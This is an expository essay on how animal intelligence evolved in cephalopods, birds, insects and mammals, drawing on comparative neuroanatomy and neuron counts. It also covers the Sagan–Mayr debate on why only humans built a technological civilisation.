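Octopuses are mostly solitary, but they have large brains, solve problems and use tools. According to Barton and Barrett, brain size among cephalopods does not correlate with how social a species is. Cephalopods also have short lives in which to use what they learn. The common cuttlefish, for example, lives for about two years. So flexible problem-solving requires neither a complex society nor a long life.

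Explanations based on foraging and danger fit cephalopods better. Schnell and colleagues cite a review that attributes cephalopods' large brains to predators, difficult foraging and intense competition for mates. Octopuses and cuttlefish chase mobile, scattered prey, whereas their relative the nautilus scavenges and has poor long-term memory. Competition for mates is a social pressure, but it doesn't require living in a group.

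Insects are another reason to doubt that social life is enough. Ants and bees have no larger brains for their size than their solitary wasp ancestors did, and social termites have simpler brains than their cockroach ancestors did. In some colonies each worker specialises, so an individual may have less to work out than a solitary insect does.

Social life could still be necessary for particular abilities. Pendleton and Clayton think cuttlefish lack the group living that may have favoured an understanding of other minds in apes and crows. They also doubt that cuttlefish memory is convergent with that of apes and crows, because they take convergence to require similar selection pressures, whereas many biologists require only independent origins. If different pressures did produce the same kind of memory, we would be more likely to find it on another planet, because its evolution would not depend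 on any one way of life.

*Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) introduces a journal issue on the evolution of animal minds and summarises the results of several newer tests. One team compared rhesus macaques, whose societies are strongly hierarchical, with the more tolerant Barbary macaques, and found no difference in their performance on social tasks. The two species may use the same skills for different purposes, such as stealing food in one and coordinating friendly contact in the other. Almost 30 years of research on chickadees, small birds that store food, supports an ecological cause more clearly. Harsh environments select for better spatial learning in these birds.

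For most abilities there is no such direct evidence. Another paper reviewed studies that compared individual animals' test scores with their survival, breeding or foraging success, and 70% of those studies found no effect. Small samples may explain some of these results. Brains could also grow larger over generations without selection for cleverness. One model of six hominin lineages reproduces many features of their increase in brain size as a side effect of selection for fertility.

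### Barton and Barrett's objection

Barton and Barrett think that researchers who collect these parallels are wrong to start with abilities such as reasoning, planning and self-control, which come from human psychology and from early attempts to reproduce human intelligence on computers. Researchers who look for human abilities will tend to rank other animals as lesser humans. Barton and Barrett observe that people ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are wingless crows.

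The history of research on bees supports the view that researchers judge animal intelligence by human standards. After researchers discovered that honeybees learn quickly, they stopped treating learning as a mark of intelligence. There may be good reasons for that change, but humans not coming top isn't one of them. The same bias can work in an animal's favour. Researchers have asked whether octopuses, like humans, understand other minds, although solitary animals might have little use for that ability.

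Barton and Barrett also argue that researchers can't tell from behaviour which mental process produced it. Many experimenters want to know whether an animal forms internal representations of absent things that it can use to work out a solution. A jay's searches may be consistent with such representations, but they are usually consistent with other explanations too, and researchers don't agree on what evidence would decide between them. Lind and Jon-And, who also contributed to the 2025 issue, similarly argue that a chimpanzee cracking a nut need not remember the whole sequence of steps, because the result of each step can become rewarding in itself and prompt the next one.

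Similar behaviour does not prove that two animals remember in the same way. *Episodic-Like Memory in a Simulation of Cuttlefish Behavior* describes a computer model in which simulated cuttlefish looked for crab after a one-hour delay and shrimp after three hours, as real cuttlefish did. The model's form of memory is therefore enough to produce those choices, but real cuttlefish may use a different form.

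The most radical part of Barton and Barrett's objection is their claim that how an animal senses, moves and explores is part of how it thinks. Many psychologists instead treat cognition as a separate stage between the senses, which supply information, and the muscles, which carry out decisions. If that were right, experimenters could adjust a test to suit each animal's body and compare the thinking that remained, but Barton and Barrett deny that anything separate would remain.

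They give two examples from primates. When experimenters performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three primate species, the animals' ability to predict the outcome varied with how opposable their thumbs were. Human infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often keep reaching there after seeing someone hide it in another. They may stop making this mistake if experimenters weight their arms during part of the test or stand them up. That would be odd if the test measured only whether a baby has a stored concept of the toy.

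An octopus has a soft body that can bend almost anywhere. Most of its neurons are in its arms, which taste what they touch and keep exploring even after amputation. Barton and Barrett therefore expect octopuses and vertebrates to solve problems in different ways even when the results look alike. They accept that behaviour converges, and that complex central brains evolved in three lineages that all move in complex ways. But they think biologists should pay much more attention to divergence and study each case of convergence against that background.

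A butterfly experiment from the same 2025 issue fits this view. *Heliconius* butterflies, which repeatedly visit the same scattered flowers, have unusually large mushroom bodies, the insect brain's centres for learning. They also have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies but are no better at learning smells, so they evolved better visual memory rather than better memory in general.

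The primate experiments show that bodies affect performance, but they do not prove that animals with different bodies share no mental processes. A dolphin that uses its tail to copy a person's leg movement has matched an action across two very different bodies, so at least some of its thinking is not confined to dolphin movements. People born blind or without hands also reason and plan much as others do, although they inherited brains that evolved along with human eyes and hands.

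### Does similar selection produce similar mechanisms?

*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) offers a possible reply to Barton and Barrett's paper, although it appeared eight years earlier. It accepts that flexible behaviour alone is weak evidence of complex thought, but argues that the evidence is stronger when such behaviour repeatedly occurs together with a variable environment and enlarged brain regions for combining information. If these three features keep appearing together in unrelated animals, they probably have a common cause, namely similar selection acting on nervous systems with few workable designs.

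Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, separately evolved back and tail fins in open water. Someone who found a tail fin on the fossil of another fully aquatic vertebrate could reasonably expect a back fin too. Similarly, evidence of a varied environment and an elaborate brain should make complex thought a more plausible explanation of an animal's behaviour.

Comparisons within several groups support the argument. Rock-dwelling gobies learn spatial tasks faster than sand-dwelling gobies and have larger forebrains. Bumblebees and honeybees show a similar pattern, as do octopuses and the nautilus.

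The paper applies the idea to *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. *Portia* waits until its victim is busy wrapping an insect, then crosses the web to attack. The wrapping movements might trigger the approach, or *Portia* might keep track of whether its victim is distracted. Most researchers would start from the first explanation because it is simpler. The paper proposes starting from the second and testing it, because jumping spiders have large brains for arachnids and *Portia* hunts varied prey in several different ways.

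As with sabre teeth, the exceptions matter too. Giant pandas, for example, have large brains for their body size despite an undemanding diet. The paper suggests that they switched to bamboo too recently for their brains to have shrunk. That may be true, but if we explain every exception this way, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. It is also uncertain how much the brain evidence adds. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, another paper from the 2025 issue, points out that nobody knows in much detail how structural changes in a brain improve thinking.

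The bigger difficulty is that the 2017 argument supports a conclusion about how complex these minds are, while the dispute is about how similar they are. The paper states that its model doesn't identify particular mental processes. Even if it is right about every animal on its list, an octopus and a crow could both have complex minds that work differently. Barton and Barrett could accept that much. The two sides disagree about how many ways there are to build a nervous system that copes with a variable world, which a list of clever animals can't show.

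Shared errors and quirks may be better evidence of a shared process than shared successes, because animals can succeed at a task without having the same errors and quirks. A rat that has learned to tell a 2-second signal from an 8-second one treats 4 seconds as the midpoint, although 5 is halfway between. Four is the geometric mean, which is twice 2 and half of 8. Humans show the same pattern in closely matched tests. When rats and pigeons wait for food that comes at a fixed time, the spread of their responses also grows in proportion to the wait. This suggests that rats, pigeons and humans all judge time by ratios, though they might have inherited the habit from a common ancestor.

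The cuttlefish equivalent of human episodic memory may well work differently from ours, because it seems to age differently. Human episodic memory declines with age, as does its equivalent in mice. The old cuttlefish that Schnell and colleagues tested were within about a month of death on average, yet they chose correctly as often as the young ones. However, with only six animals in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest decline.

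## Similar brain circuits built from different parts

A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has nothing that looks like the folded, layered cortex of an ape. Yet ravens did at least as well as apes in Kabadayi and Osvath's planning tests with tools. Behaviour can't show whether the two animals solved the problem the same way, but anatomists can compare their brains directly.

### Levels at which brains can match

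Two brains can match in the tasks they perform, such as finding food that the animal hid earlier. They can also match in computation, the steps that turn information from the senses into a choice, or in circuits, the patterns of connections between neurons that carry out those steps. Circuits consist of different types of cell, which biologists now tell apart mainly by the genes active in each one. Two brains can share cell types, and those cell types can share a developmental origin, which is where and when they form in the embryo. Finally, brains can match in their genes and in the stretches of DNA that switch those genes on and off.

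Similar brain circuits can consist of different components, just as similar behaviour can come from different mental processes. An engineer, for example, can follow much the same wiring plan with valves or transistors. Brains with the same components can also differ in their circuits, mental processes and behaviour.

### Karten and Puelles

The pallium is the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds have clumps of neurons instead. Many of these clumps are in a large bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), which lies below another region, the hyperpallium. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* reports that neuroanatomists a century ago concluded from the lack of layers that birds act largely by reflex.

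In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeons' brains and found a route much like one in the neocortex. Signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to a set of input neurons in the pallium. The input neurons pass the signals to integrating neurons, which combine them and pass the result to output neurons, whose long fibres leave the pallium. In mammals, the three sets of neurons mostly occupy different layers of the same patch of cortex, while in the DVR they form separate clumps. Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their last common ancestor.

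A few decades later, the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and came to the opposite conclusion, that the neocortex and the DVR had evolved independently. The neocortex grows from the top of the embryonic pallium, but the DVR grows from a lower part, which in mammals mostly forms the amygdala and an area that processes smells.

Studies of gene activity have not settled whether Karten was right. *Comparative Principles for Next-Generation Neuroscience* cites work by Dugas-Ford and colleagues that supports him by matching input and output neurons in birds to those in the neocortex. But *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns* examined six genes that mark the neocortex's output layers, and in chicks the activity of only two fit the matching connections.

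### Three studies from 2025

In February 2025, *Science* published three papers that compared cells as well as circuits. In one of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied chicks, geckos and mice. They injected embryos with a chemical that marks cells as they form, and later checked where the marked neurons were. By repeating this at early, middle and late stages, they worked out the order in which each circuit's neurons form.

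In mice, output neurons form first and many integrating neurons last. In the chick's DVR, input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form at that level of the brain don't join the sensory circuit. The hyperpallium was a harder test of the idea that these circuits evolved independently, because it grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex. There, neurons formed in the middle and late stages settled at all three points in the circuit, so when a neuron formed did not predict its job.

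A gecko's DVR develops in much the same order as a chick's, but in its dorsal cortex the output neurons form first, as in mice. The mammalian order may therefore be an old one that birds lost. This result is tentative, because the gecko experiment used only eight embryos.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count a circuit as inherited only if it develops in a corresponding way from the corresponding part of the embryo. Other biologists count cells as homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor, if the same genes are active in them, wherever they form. Development could have changed in the 320 million years since birds and mammals separated, so a different order of development does not prove an independent origin.

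Rueda-Alaña and colleagues measured gene activity in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons, all from the early stages, and grouped equal numbers from each species by similarity. All four groups of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, contained a mix of both species. Excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons and form the three-part route, mostly grouped by species. In four of their six groups, more than 85% of the cells came from one species.

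The team also used a mathematical model to grow random networks according to each species' timetable. The chick and mouse networks developed similar spontaneous activity, which shows that different timetables can lead to similar activity. But because the model's connections were random, it does little to explain why real circuits are connected in the particular ways they are.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) mapped the whole chicken pallium apart from the olfactory bulb. The team recorded gene activity in about 92,000 cells from adults and 142,000 from embryos, then compared the adult cells with those of mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory cell types had clear counterparts in mice, as did several excitatory types in the hippocampus, but the excitatory neurons elsewhere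 in the pallium had diverged.

If Karten was right about ancestry, the DVR's input neurons should resemble those in layer 4 of the neocortex. Zaremba and colleagues found that one type, in the areas that receive sensory signals, more closely resembles neurons in the mouse's piriform cortex, which processes smells. They suggest that the bird cells may descend from older neurons that handled smell.

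They also found convergence within a single brain. The hyperpallium and a large part of the DVR called the nidopallium grow from different parts of the embryo. Most of their neurons have different patterns of gene activity until shortly before hatching, but in adults many are almost indistinguishable. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* reports an earlier suggestion that the two regions independently came to use similar developmental programmes. Cells can have similar gene activity without sharing an origin, which complicates comparisons between species.

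The third study, by Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), is *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*. It examined the short stretches of DNA that work as switches for genes. The team trained separate deep learning models on human, mouse and chicken DNA to predict from a stretch's sequence which type of brain cell uses it. They then gave the mouse and human models chicken DNA. If those models assigned it to the right type of cell, the species probably control their genes in similar ways.

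The models did this well for inhibitory neurons and for cells that aren't neurons, but less well for individual types of excitatory neuron. One switch, inside the gene *Foxp2*, is 94.9% identical in mice and chickens. Hecker and colleagues attached the chicken version to a gene for a fluorescent protein and injected it into a mouse's brain. The protein appeared mainly in the striatum, a region below the pallium, as the models had predicted.

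All three teams found one good match by genes among excitatory neurons, between a bird region called the mesopallium and the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. But mesopallial neurons mostly connect to other parts of the forebrain, while some of the deep-layer cells they resemble send signals to the thalamus. The neurons that match best by connections are therefore a different set.

### What birds and mammals inherited

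Quanta Magazine asked three neuroscientists whether Karten or Puelles had been right. Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains, chose Puelles. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the study of chicks, geckos and mice, said both were right. The circuits do seem to be alike, as Karten thought, but much of the likeness seems to have evolved separately, as Puelles thought. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who also worked on that study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

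Birds and mammals both inherited many parts, including a pallium, most types of inhibitory neuron and several types of neuron in the hippocampus. *Adult Striatal Neurogenesis* adds that the region below the pallium develops in very similar ways in both groups. The 2025 papers suggest, however, that the excitatory neurons linking these inherited parts into a three-part route evolved separately.

Some researchers think more of the circuit was inherited. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the neocortex's basic connections back to the earliest vertebrates. Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026) describes salamander research from Tosches's laboratory suggesting that the mammalian cortex evolved from modified ancient cell types rather than new ones. Puelles's argument also depends on the divisions of the embryonic pallium, and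 *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* reports that biologists still disagree about how many there are. If the ancestor already had a simple version of the circuit, the two groups elaborated it separately, which is closer to parallelism than to convergence.

The finished circuits aren't identical either. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* points out that integrating neurons in birds send more signals back to the earlier stage, and that input neurons in the DVR connect directly to the striatum. Birds may therefore have a shorter path from sensory information to the choice of movement. Both groups still arrange incoming signals as a map of the body and have columns of connected neurons.

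*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four further features that evolved separately in birds and mammals and may be hard to replace in a clever brain. They are a large number of neurons that combine information, a region like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to the regions that combine information, and patterns of activity that support working memory. But birds and mammals both inherited dopamine neurons from their common ancestor, so a brain that started without them might have evolved something else.

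### Neuron counts

Güntürkün observes that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. This is partly because birds pack neurons more tightly. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) dissolved the brains of 28 bird species into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2007) had used the same method on monkeys in *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains*, as had Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) on humans in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*.

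| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in pallium (cortex in primates) | Neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 150 million |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 150 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 70 million |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion | 60 million |

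The macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than the macaque has in its cortex, although the macaw's brain weighs only a quarter as much. The difference in neuron density is larger in the pallium than in the brain as a whole, because most of a primate's neurons are in the cerebellum, where they are small and tightly packed. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

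Ravens have fewer neurons than apes, even though theirs are tightly packed. A chimpanzee's cortex has several billion neurons, and a human's has about thirteen times as many as a raven's pallium. Either some of those extra neurons do things that the planning tests don't measure, or ravens use theirs more efficiently. The total for the whole brain is an even poorer guide to intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and another team reported in 2014 that an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum.

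### The octopus

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, fewer than a raven. In the 1960s, the zoologist J. Z. Young counted roughly 350 million of them in the arms. Most of the rest are in two large lobes behind the eyes, which leaves about 40 million in the central brain.

That brain surrounds the oesophagus, so food passes through the middle of it. *Cephalopod Brains* (Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) describes it as clusters of neurons, called ganglia, that have fused into more than 30 lobes. One of these, the vertical lobe, has over 25 million cells. Together with a neighbouring lobe, it forms the largest centre for learning and memory known in any invertebrate.

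Octopuses and vertebrates both inherited neurons and much of the basic set of genes that neurons use. The gene *Pax-6* is active in the developing eyes and the front of the brain in both squid and vertebrates, and several other genes mark out regions of the embryonic brain in a similar order. Shigeno and colleagues use such evidence to propose octopus counterparts for the cerebral cortex, the spinal cord and other vertebrate structures. But they describe the molecular evidence as mixed, and quote an earlier view that matching octopus brain lobes to vertebrate brain regions is "unrealistic".

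Octopuses and humans clearly differ in how they control movement. The human cortex has a map of the body, and stimulating a point on the map moves a particular body part. When researchers stimulated the octopus's higher motor centres, they found no such map. A map organised around joints would be little use to such a flexible animal, and much of the detailed control takes place in the arms.

Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for making an intelligent brain, at least within vertebrates, but that outside them "it's a wild west". The range within vertebrates may be narrow because there are few good ways to process information, or because all vertebrates start with a thalamus, a pallium and the same inhibitory neurons. Octopuses solve problems without a thalamus or a pallium, which favours the second explanation.

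Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, argue that a small set of traits for visually guided movement in three dimensions helped vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods evolve complex brains. If so, unrelated brains may perform similar tasks even where their anatomy has little in common.

### Energy, wiring and signal speed

Physics limits every nervous system, whatever its ancestry. Sending signals takes energy because a neuron must then pump charged atoms back across its membrane. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. A larger brain evolves only if its benefits to the animal outweigh the need for extra food. The amount of energy each neuron uses can vary, though. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and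 colleagues (2022) found that pigeon neurons use about a third as much glucose as mammalian ones, which may help to explain how birds can sustain so many.

Wiring takes up space. If every neuron in a group of *n* had a direct link to every other, the number of links would be

n(n − 1) / 2

which is about 500,000 for a thousand neurons and 500 billion for a million. No large brain could hold that much wiring, so each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and most connections are short. Layers and clumps can both keep neurons that communicate often close together, which may be why either arrangement works.

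Long connections also cause delays. In a bare nerve fibre, speed rises roughly with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires a fibre four times as wide, with sixteen times the cross-sectional area. Vertebrates avoid much of this extra width by wrapping many of their fibres in myelin, a fatty insulation that cephalopods lack. A frog's insulated fibre 12 micrometres wide carries signals at about 25 metres a second. A squid needs a fibre about 500 micrometres wide, with more than 1,700 times the cross-sectional area, to reach the same speed.

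Signals in a thin bare nerve fibre typically travel at 2 metres a second, so they take a full second to travel a metre and back. An octopus arm that had to wait for instructions from the brain would often react too late, which may be one reason why so many of the animal's neurons are in its arms. A nervous system made of other materials would face the same trade-offs, but with different numbers. If its signals travelled a hundred times faster, an animal could have a much larger brain, or spread its neurons through a much larger body, before delays became a problem.

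## Why only one lineage on Earth built a technological civilisation

In "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids" (*Science*, 1964), George Gaylord Simpson accepted that so large a universe must contain many planets with life. But he denied that life's history on Earth was a useful guide to biology elsewhere, according to *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (Conway Morris, 2003). He argued that humans were the product of one long chain of causes, and that a different chain would not have produced them. In an extract on daviddarling.info, Simpson calls the whole enterprise "a gamble at the most adverse odds with history".

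Sagan thought this answered the wrong question. In a debate with Ernst Mayr, first published in a newsletter in 1995, he asked only for "the functional equivalent of humans", meaning any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes, however they had evolved. Both men thought life was probably common, but they disagreed about how often it leads to such creatures, because Mayr could find only one lineage on Earth that had produced them.

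Mayr pointed out that for about 2 billion years life consisted only of bacteria and similar cells, and that none of their lineages became intelligent. Nor did any of the millions of species of plants and fungi. Of the 60 to 80 major lineages of early animals, he credited only the one that includes vertebrates with genuine intelligence. Within it, only one primate reached the level a civilisation needs. Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species had existed, and only one had founded a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, had evolved scores of times. To explain the difference, he suggested that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence or it is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

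Nobody knows how many species there have been. Lineweaver estimates about 100 million and Mayr about 50 billion. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, counts only living species and gets odds of about one in 10 million. In any case, species are not separate attempts at building a technological civilisation. Two beetle species whose ancestors split 100,000 years ago have nearly the same body and way of life, so if one has no prospect of building a radio telescope, neither does the other. Mayr's method of counting how few lineages produced a trait would also make any unique trait look almost impossible. Only one major lineage of animals produced the elephant's trunk, only one class within that lineage, and only one order within that class.

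Sagan replied that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", other things being equal, and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants had done very well without it. Sagan objected that our ancestors were single-celled, so some single-celled lineages did eventually evolve intelligence. But Mayr meant the lineages that stayed single-celled, and as Lineweaver points out, bacteria have had another 3 billion years since their ancestors split from ours, without evolving intelligence.

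Sagan's better argument was that we should count planets rather than species. Mayr treated Earth as a fair sample when he counted its species. On that assumption, Sagan said, planets with life typically produce a technological species well within their star's lifetime, since Earth has done so and the Sun has about 5 billion years left. If one planet is too small a sample for that conclusion, it is also too small for Mayr's. Sagan was right that the odds per planet matter more here, although we can learn very little about them from a single planet.

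Sagan also thought that any civilisation that lasted would develop radio. He argued that asteroids and comets eventually strike every inhabited planet, and that only a society with radar and similar technology could track and deflect them, so natural selection would remove the rest. Mayr found this totally unrealistic and asked how surviving an earlier impact could select for electronic know-how. Sagan's argument may explain which civilisations survive, but it doesn't explain how a species comes to build one.

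### The trend towards larger brains

Sagan's claim about the fossil record rests mainly on the work of Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and extinct animals. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so Jerison devised the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected at its body weight:

EQ = actual brain weight / expected brain weight

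In one common version, the expected brain weight in grams is 0.12 × (body weight in grams)^(2/3). A mammal weighing 70 kilograms should then have a brain of about 204 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams, which gives an EQ of about 7.4, compared with an average of about 1 for living mammals.

Jerison plotted EQ over the past 200 million years, and the highest line on his graph climbs towards the present. When Lineweaver asked Frank Drake for the strongest evidence that evolution tends to produce human-like intelligence, Drake pointed to this kind of record. He said that brains had steadily become more capable in all kinds of animals, and that mass extinctions might have helped, because cleverer animals cope better with sudden change.

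Lineweaver objects that Jerison chose to plot EQ because humans have the highest. Anyone who picks the most extreme trait of a living species and traces it back through that species' ancestors will find a trend, since the ancestors were less extreme. Lineweaver illustrates this with a similar graph for noses. Elephants have the longest, so their "nasalisation quotient" rises towards the present, but nobody concludes that evolution favours long noses. Humans also have unusually small brain regions for smell, and the same method would imply that evolution generally favours shrinking them.

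The lines on Jerison's graph also range from those representing a single species to those representing thousands. When Lineweaver excludes the line leading to humans, most of the others are flat, including those for monkeys and apes. The exceptions are birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores. He attributes these exceptions to the genetic controls those animals share with us.

Better data now exist for mammals. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, used brain and body weights from 1,504 species to reconstruct how relative brain size changed along each branch of the mammal family tree. They found a trend towards larger brains in only three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. This rules out the general trend Drake described, at least in mammals. It also contradicts Lineweaver's flat line for monkeys and apes, because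 the trend was strongest in primates. Primate brains grew along more than 80% of branches and have been growing relative to body size for over 55 million years. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals.

Venditti and colleagues also found a fault in the older measures, which assume that brain weight rises with body weight at the same proportional rate in mammals of every size. In the largest mammals, the rate is about 44% lower than in the smallest. EQ is therefore calculated using an expected brain weight that is too high for very large animals. *Genetic basis of brain size evolution in cetaceans* gives baleen whales an average EQ of 0.21, about a fifth of the mammal average, although a bowhead whale's brain weighs nearly twice as much as a human's. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* reports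 that the relationship between brain and body weight is also curved in birds.

EQ also depends on which animals are used to calculate the expected brain weight. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, estimate that *Dorudon*, an extinct whale, weighed about 1,020 kilograms and had a brain of 883 grams. Their formula for all mammals gives it an EQ of about 0.5, meaning its brain was about half the expected weight. Their formula for hoofed land mammals, the whales' closest relatives on land, gives an EQ of about 1.05, meaning its brain was close to the expected weight.

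Lineweaver also argues from geography, without relying on EQ, that if human-like intelligence were so useful, animals on separate continents should have evolved it independently. South America and Australia were islands for tens of millions of years, and neither produced a technological species. South America's capuchin monkeys, which use tools and learn from one another, may have come closest. But their ancestors were already primates when they reached the continent, so even a capuchin civilisation would not have been a fully independent case.

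### Clever dolphins without technology

Brain size would be a poor predictor of technology even if it had increased in every lineage. Lineweaver gives both dolphins and humans an encephalisation quotient (brain size relative to body size) of about 8. He says dolphins have not built radio telescopes, though they have had brains this large for about 20 million years.

His figure for dolphins is too high. *Anatomical and volumetric description of the guiana dolphin (Sotalia guianensis) brain* gives 4.69 for the Guiana dolphin, 4.47 for the bottlenose dolphin, and about 2 to 6.3 for the dolphin family. Dolphins are therefore well short of humans, though they still have larger brains for their size than any other living animals except us.

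The figure of 20 million years also needs adjusting. Waugh and Thewissen report that most researchers date the last big increase in brain size in the group that includes dolphins to the middle Miocene, about 16 to 12 million years ago. But earlier toothed whales already had fairly large brains. *New records of the dolphin Albertocetus meffordorum* gives EQs of about 1.2 to 3.0 for species that lived more than 23 million years ago. Even counting only from the middle Miocene, dolphins have had large brains for several times as long as humans have.

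The neuroscientist Paul Manger argued that dolphins' brains, which contain many heat-producing cells, grew to produce heat as the oceans cooled, rather than for the sake of intelligence. If he were right, we could learn little from dolphins about where intelligence leads. Marino and colleagues reply that toothed whales' bodies became smaller during the cooling, although larger bodies would have held heat better. They also point to what dolphins and whales can do. For example, groups of killer whales that share the same waters have their own dialects and ways of feeding.

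A weaker version of Lineweaver's point still holds after the corrections. Dolphins show that a large brain, a complex society and some culture can last for millions of years without leading to technology. We can't tell from them what would have happened if they had evolved hands, or brains as large for their body size as ours.

### What made humans the exception

The benefits of greater intelligence do not always outweigh its drawbacks. Dornhaus compares bumblebees with some cactus bees in the south-western United States, which feed from a single species of cactus and hatch knowing what its flowers look like and how to handle them. A bumblebee can learn to feed from almost any flower, but a young one may waste a lot of time learning to recognise flowers at all. The cactus bee does better if the flowers never change, and learning doesn't help if they change so fast that yesterday's experience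 is useless. Learning is an advantage only between these extremes, as Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis would predict.

Even then, an animal has to feed its brain, spend time exploring instead of eating, and survive its mistakes. Evolution stops favouring greater intelligence when it would leave an animal with fewer offspring. That is a good explanation of why most lineages didn't become more intelligent, but it doesn't explain why humans did. Many other large mammals, including other primates, also lived on the African savannah, and Dornhaus notes that none of them became nearly as intelligent.

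Mayr favoured an explanation from the palaeontologist Steven Stanley. Human babies are helpless while their brains finish growing, and a mother needs her arms to climb trees. Mothers could carry such babies only after our ancestors had left the trees for good, so very large brains could not evolve until then. This would explain why not all apes with grasping hands and complex societies evolved such brains.

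Hands and dry land also matter for technology. A dolphin can hold a sponge on its snout, but it can't easily tie a knot or shape a stone. An octopus has excellent arms but lives underwater, where fires don't burn, and without fire there is no obvious way to smelt metal. Crows live on land but have to do delicate work with a beak. Chimpanzees have hands, live on land and learn to use tools from one another, yet they haven't built a technological civilisation, so these advantages together are not enough.

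Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, reviews the usual explanations and finds most of the supposed requirements in other animals. Several dinosaurs walked on two legs, and *Troodon* had a grasping hand with an opposable digit. Cooking, richer food and better foraging can all help feed a large brain, and other animals could in principle use them too. But Arold accepts that the combination may be rare even if its parts are common.

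Suppose a technological civilisation needs five traits, each of which occurs in one lineage in 20. If the traits were independent, all five would occur together in only one lineage in 3.2 million. But they aren't independent. Animals that use tools gain more from learning from one another, for instance, so all five could occur together far more often.

That kind of mutual support may also explain why human brains grew so fast. A larger brain can learn more techniques, and better techniques bring in more food to fuel a larger brain. Being able to learn techniques also becomes more useful as the group accumulates more of them, which continues the cycle. The cycle can start only in a species that already has something worth learning, so it would be rare. Venditti and colleagues mention escalating feedback between brains and behaviour as one possible reason for the trend in primates.

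The archaeological record fits this account only in part. Brains expanded over the last 2 million years, yet Dornhaus dates a truly human degree of innovation, such as varied stone tools and jewellery, to about 50,000 years ago. If culture was driving brain growth all that time, most of that culture left little trace in stone artefacts. *Homo floresiensis*, a very small human relative from Indonesia, also fits the account poorly because, according to Arold, its tools were as advanced as those of human species with brains three times as large.

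Dornhaus prefers to explain the human brain by sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates, as the peacock's tail does even though it hinders the bird. She follows the psychologist Geoffrey Miller in suggesting that the brain grew this way. That would explain why it grew so quickly, why our close relatives have nothing like it, and why human numbers do not seem to have risen as it grew. Sexual selection often exaggerates a trait to a degree found in no related species, so we should not expect a brain like ours to have evolved twice.

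The comparison with the peacock's tail is only weak evidence against alien civilisations, because extravagant ornaments are extremely common even though that particular tail is unique. How often mate choice produces a large brain depends on how many other ornaments are available, and nobody knows that. Men and women both have large brains, whereas only the peacock has the tail, so the explanation requires both sexes to have been choosy. Dornhaus also says that a scientific explanation of human intelligence should predict how intelligent unstudied species will be. Mate choice predicts very little about that, because the preference could have settled on almost any trait.

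If she is right, though, the human mind partly reflects what our ancestors happened to find attractive, and we would have no reason to expect the same tastes in a species that became intelligent by solving problems of food or shelter.

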